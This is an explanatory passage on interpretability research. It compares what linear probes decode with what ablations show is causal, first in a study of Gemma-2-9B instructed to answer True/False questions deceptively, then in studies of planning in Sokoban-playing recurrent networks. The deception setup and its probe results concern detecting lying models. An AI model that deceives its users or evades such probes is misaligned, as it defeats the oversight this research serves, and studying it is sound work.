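*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) directly compares what a probe weights with what changes the output. It studies Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a transformer from 2024. The model was told to respond deceptively when answering "True" or "False" to factual statements. The probe was a single direction in layer 20 that separates true statements from false ones.

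They ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder rather than the layer's own units. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned list of 16,384. Each direction $d_i$ is called a feature and has a strength $f_i$ that depends on the input. One ranking sorted the features by $|w^\top d_i|$, their alignment with the probe's weights $w$. The other sorted them by how strongly a small change in $f_i$ affects the difference between the scores for "True" and "False".

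The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 features. The overlap was also between 11% and 14% for the top 16, 50 and 200. This is far more than the 0.6 features out of 100 expected by chance, but most of the probe's top features are still missing from the other list.

Tiwari and colleagues then removed sets of features by subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the activation. Removing sixteen features that were on both lists changed the answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 such features changed it on 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed the answer on 6%, and removing random features changed it on 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. In a further test, they computed the rankings on half the data and removed features on the other half. The answer changed on 12.2% of statements for shared features, 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random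 ones, so the gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller.

Another comparison used sets of 16 features throughout and repeated the test with five random seeds.

| What they removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Features that contribute most to the probe's output, counting their strength | 17.6% |
| Features in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Features with the strongest effect per small change | 5.4% |
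| Random features | 0.8% |

The first row is the most relevant to reading probe weights. Tiwari and colleagues chose its features using only the probe and the features' strengths, without looking at the model's answers. Yet removing these features changed nearly as many answers as removing the probe's whole direction, which changed 18.1%. Alignment alone doesn't reflect how strongly a feature varies or whether it is active at all, just as a raw probe weight doesn't reflect a unit's scale. The result is therefore much stronger evidence against rankings by unscaled weights than against probes. The fourth row shows that sensitivity to small changes is also a poor guide, so the 12% overlap doesn't measure how much of the probe's list the model uses.

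Removing a feature sets it to zero, which deletes its average as well as its variation. Removing the features changed 90 of 800 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". Part of this imbalance arises because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times, but 12% of the "True" answers changed, compared with 4% of the "False" ones. Tiwari and colleagues take the consistent direction as a sign of causal control, but it would also appear if the features pushed every statement towards "True" by the same amount. Replacing the features with their averages instead of zero would help distinguish these two explanations.

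Removing more features can change fewer answers. Removing the top 96 shared features changed 31% of answers, but removing all 126 changed only 10%, because the last 30 had the opposite effect on the answer. A group ablation may therefore have a small effect even when the group contains units with large effects, because those effects can cancel. All of these results come from one model, layer, probe and autoencoder.

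### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets on a small grid. The player can't pull, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Several researchers have studied recurrent networks called DRCs that learned the game by trial and error, and their work moves from probes to interventions and then to the network's weights. A DRC has three convolutional LSTM layers, which it runs three times before each move. In every layer, $h$ and $c$ each have 32 channels, which are the units here. Each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board.

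Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained one set of probes to predict the direction in which a box will next leave each square, if any does, and a second set to predict the direction from which the player will next enter it. Each probe read only the 32 cell values at that square. Adding the values from the eight neighbouring squares made little difference, but adding neighbouring squares helped a great deal when the probes read the raw board instead. The network therefore appears to store its plan for each square at that square, and probes could read the plan from any of the three layers.

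To test this, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels for the player's route and 200 for a box's route, each with a short and a long way to the goal. The network normally took the short one. At every step, they added the probe's weight vector for "never" to the cell state on squares of the short route. They also added the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route, until the player or box had passed. They counted a level as a success if the network solved it by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar length. The table gives success rates in per cent.

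| Layer | Player's route: probe | Player's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random vectors often worked too, probably because anything that disturbs the short route can make the network take the long one. The 56.2% success rate in the first layer is therefore less impressive than it would look without this control.

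Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a separately trained DRC on hard standard levels. Their probes had a lasso penalty and read $h$ and $c$ from all three layers, 192 numbers per square. Adding a fixed vector was not enough on these levels, so they made the smallest edit that raises a class's score to a chosen value $\alpha$:

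$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\; \alpha - p^\top h)$$

Here $p$ is the probe's weight vector for that class. If the score is already high enough, the state doesn't change. They also set the scores of the other classes to zero and searched for the $\alpha$ that worked best. The table compares how well each probe predicted (its F1 score, where 100 is perfect) with how often the edit changed the network's action as intended. The last column counts a success if any of the alternatives worked.

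| Probe | F1 | Action changed, average (%) | Action changed, best alternative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of player | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The player's direction and the next box were fairly easy to decode, but editing them rarely had the intended effect. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced a worse plan on the network and then stopped intervening, the network usually found a better plan and followed it. They suspect that the plan survived on the squares they hadn't edited. The network also receives the whole board as input at every step, so it can rebuild a plan from that.

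A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that they could read the plan in this network without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels of $h$ and found 20 that become active on squares from which a box will be pushed in a particular direction. Another 10 do the same for the player's moves, and 29 combine several directions. They call these 59 "path channels". The other 37 mostly represent the next action or the positions of objects, or have no clear meaning.

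Their ablation deals with the problem of later input by setting a channel's previous value to zero and letting the network recompute the channel from the current board and the other channels. This removes what the channel had stored but keeps what the network can recompute. Ablating all the path channels lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6%, while ablating the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. To compare sets of equal size, they also ablated 37 path channels chosen at random, which lowered the share by 41.3%.

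They also compared edits to the channels with the earlier edits based on probes, counting a success if any alternative action worked.

| What they edited | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Boxes: probe | 82.5 |
| Boxes: channels | 86.3 |
| Player: probe | 20.7 |
| Player: channels | 53.2 |
| Channels for the next action, at the player's square | 98.9 |
| Channels for the next action, across the board | 99.7 |

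Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had found a predictive representation and not a causal one, because the probes also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. The evidence for this is good for the player's moves, but for boxes the gap between the probe's direction and the channels is under four points, with margins of error of more than two points on each side. For boxes, then, the probe had located a direction that works almost as well as the channels. The highest scores belong to channels that hold only the next action, just before the output, so a high success rate can mean that a unit is close to the output rather than that it stores the plan.

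The same paper tested whether this network depends on $c$ or $h$. Replacing $c$ with its average at the first of the three runs before each move lowered the share of solved levels by 21%, while the same change to $h$ left the network unable to solve any. Information from earlier steps evidently reaches later ones mainly through $h$, although one would expect an LSTM to carry it in the memory cell, $c$. Bush and colleagues' edits to $c$ worked in their own DRC, so the choice between $c$ and $h$ needs testing in each network.

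The probe results had correctly indicated that the network plans square by square, that it represents the directions of future moves, and that its plan for the boxes drives its behaviour. The probes missed several things, partly because of how the researchers had defined the labels. For example, one box may have to move right across a square now, and another may have to move down across the same square much later. The label covers only the next push, so a probe cannot detect the later one. The network stores the later push in separate long-term channels and moves it to a short-term channel once the first push is done.

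Many channels are also offset from the board by a square or two. A probe that reads only one square gets a neighbouring square's value from such a channel, and may give the channel little weight even though it holds part of the plan. Two equally good routes for a box are both visible in the channels at first, and one then suppresses the other. The 2024 study, by contrast, had found no sign that the network holds competing plans at the same time.

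After finding the channels, Taufeeque and colleagues could look for the cause in the network's weights. The connections between channels for different directions are mostly inhibitory, and when they set those between "down" and "right" to zero, both routes stayed active. Other connections extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Walls create negative values, which spread back along a route and cancel it. When a route had collapsed next to a negative value, making that value positive preserved the route 85% of the time in long-term channels and 49% in short-term ones.

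Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the state by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels of up to 25 × 25 squares. Before the change, it failed on levels larger than 15 × 15. Four more networks with different random seeds developed similar channels and connections, though at different channel numbers. Taufeeque and colleagues still can't explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another.
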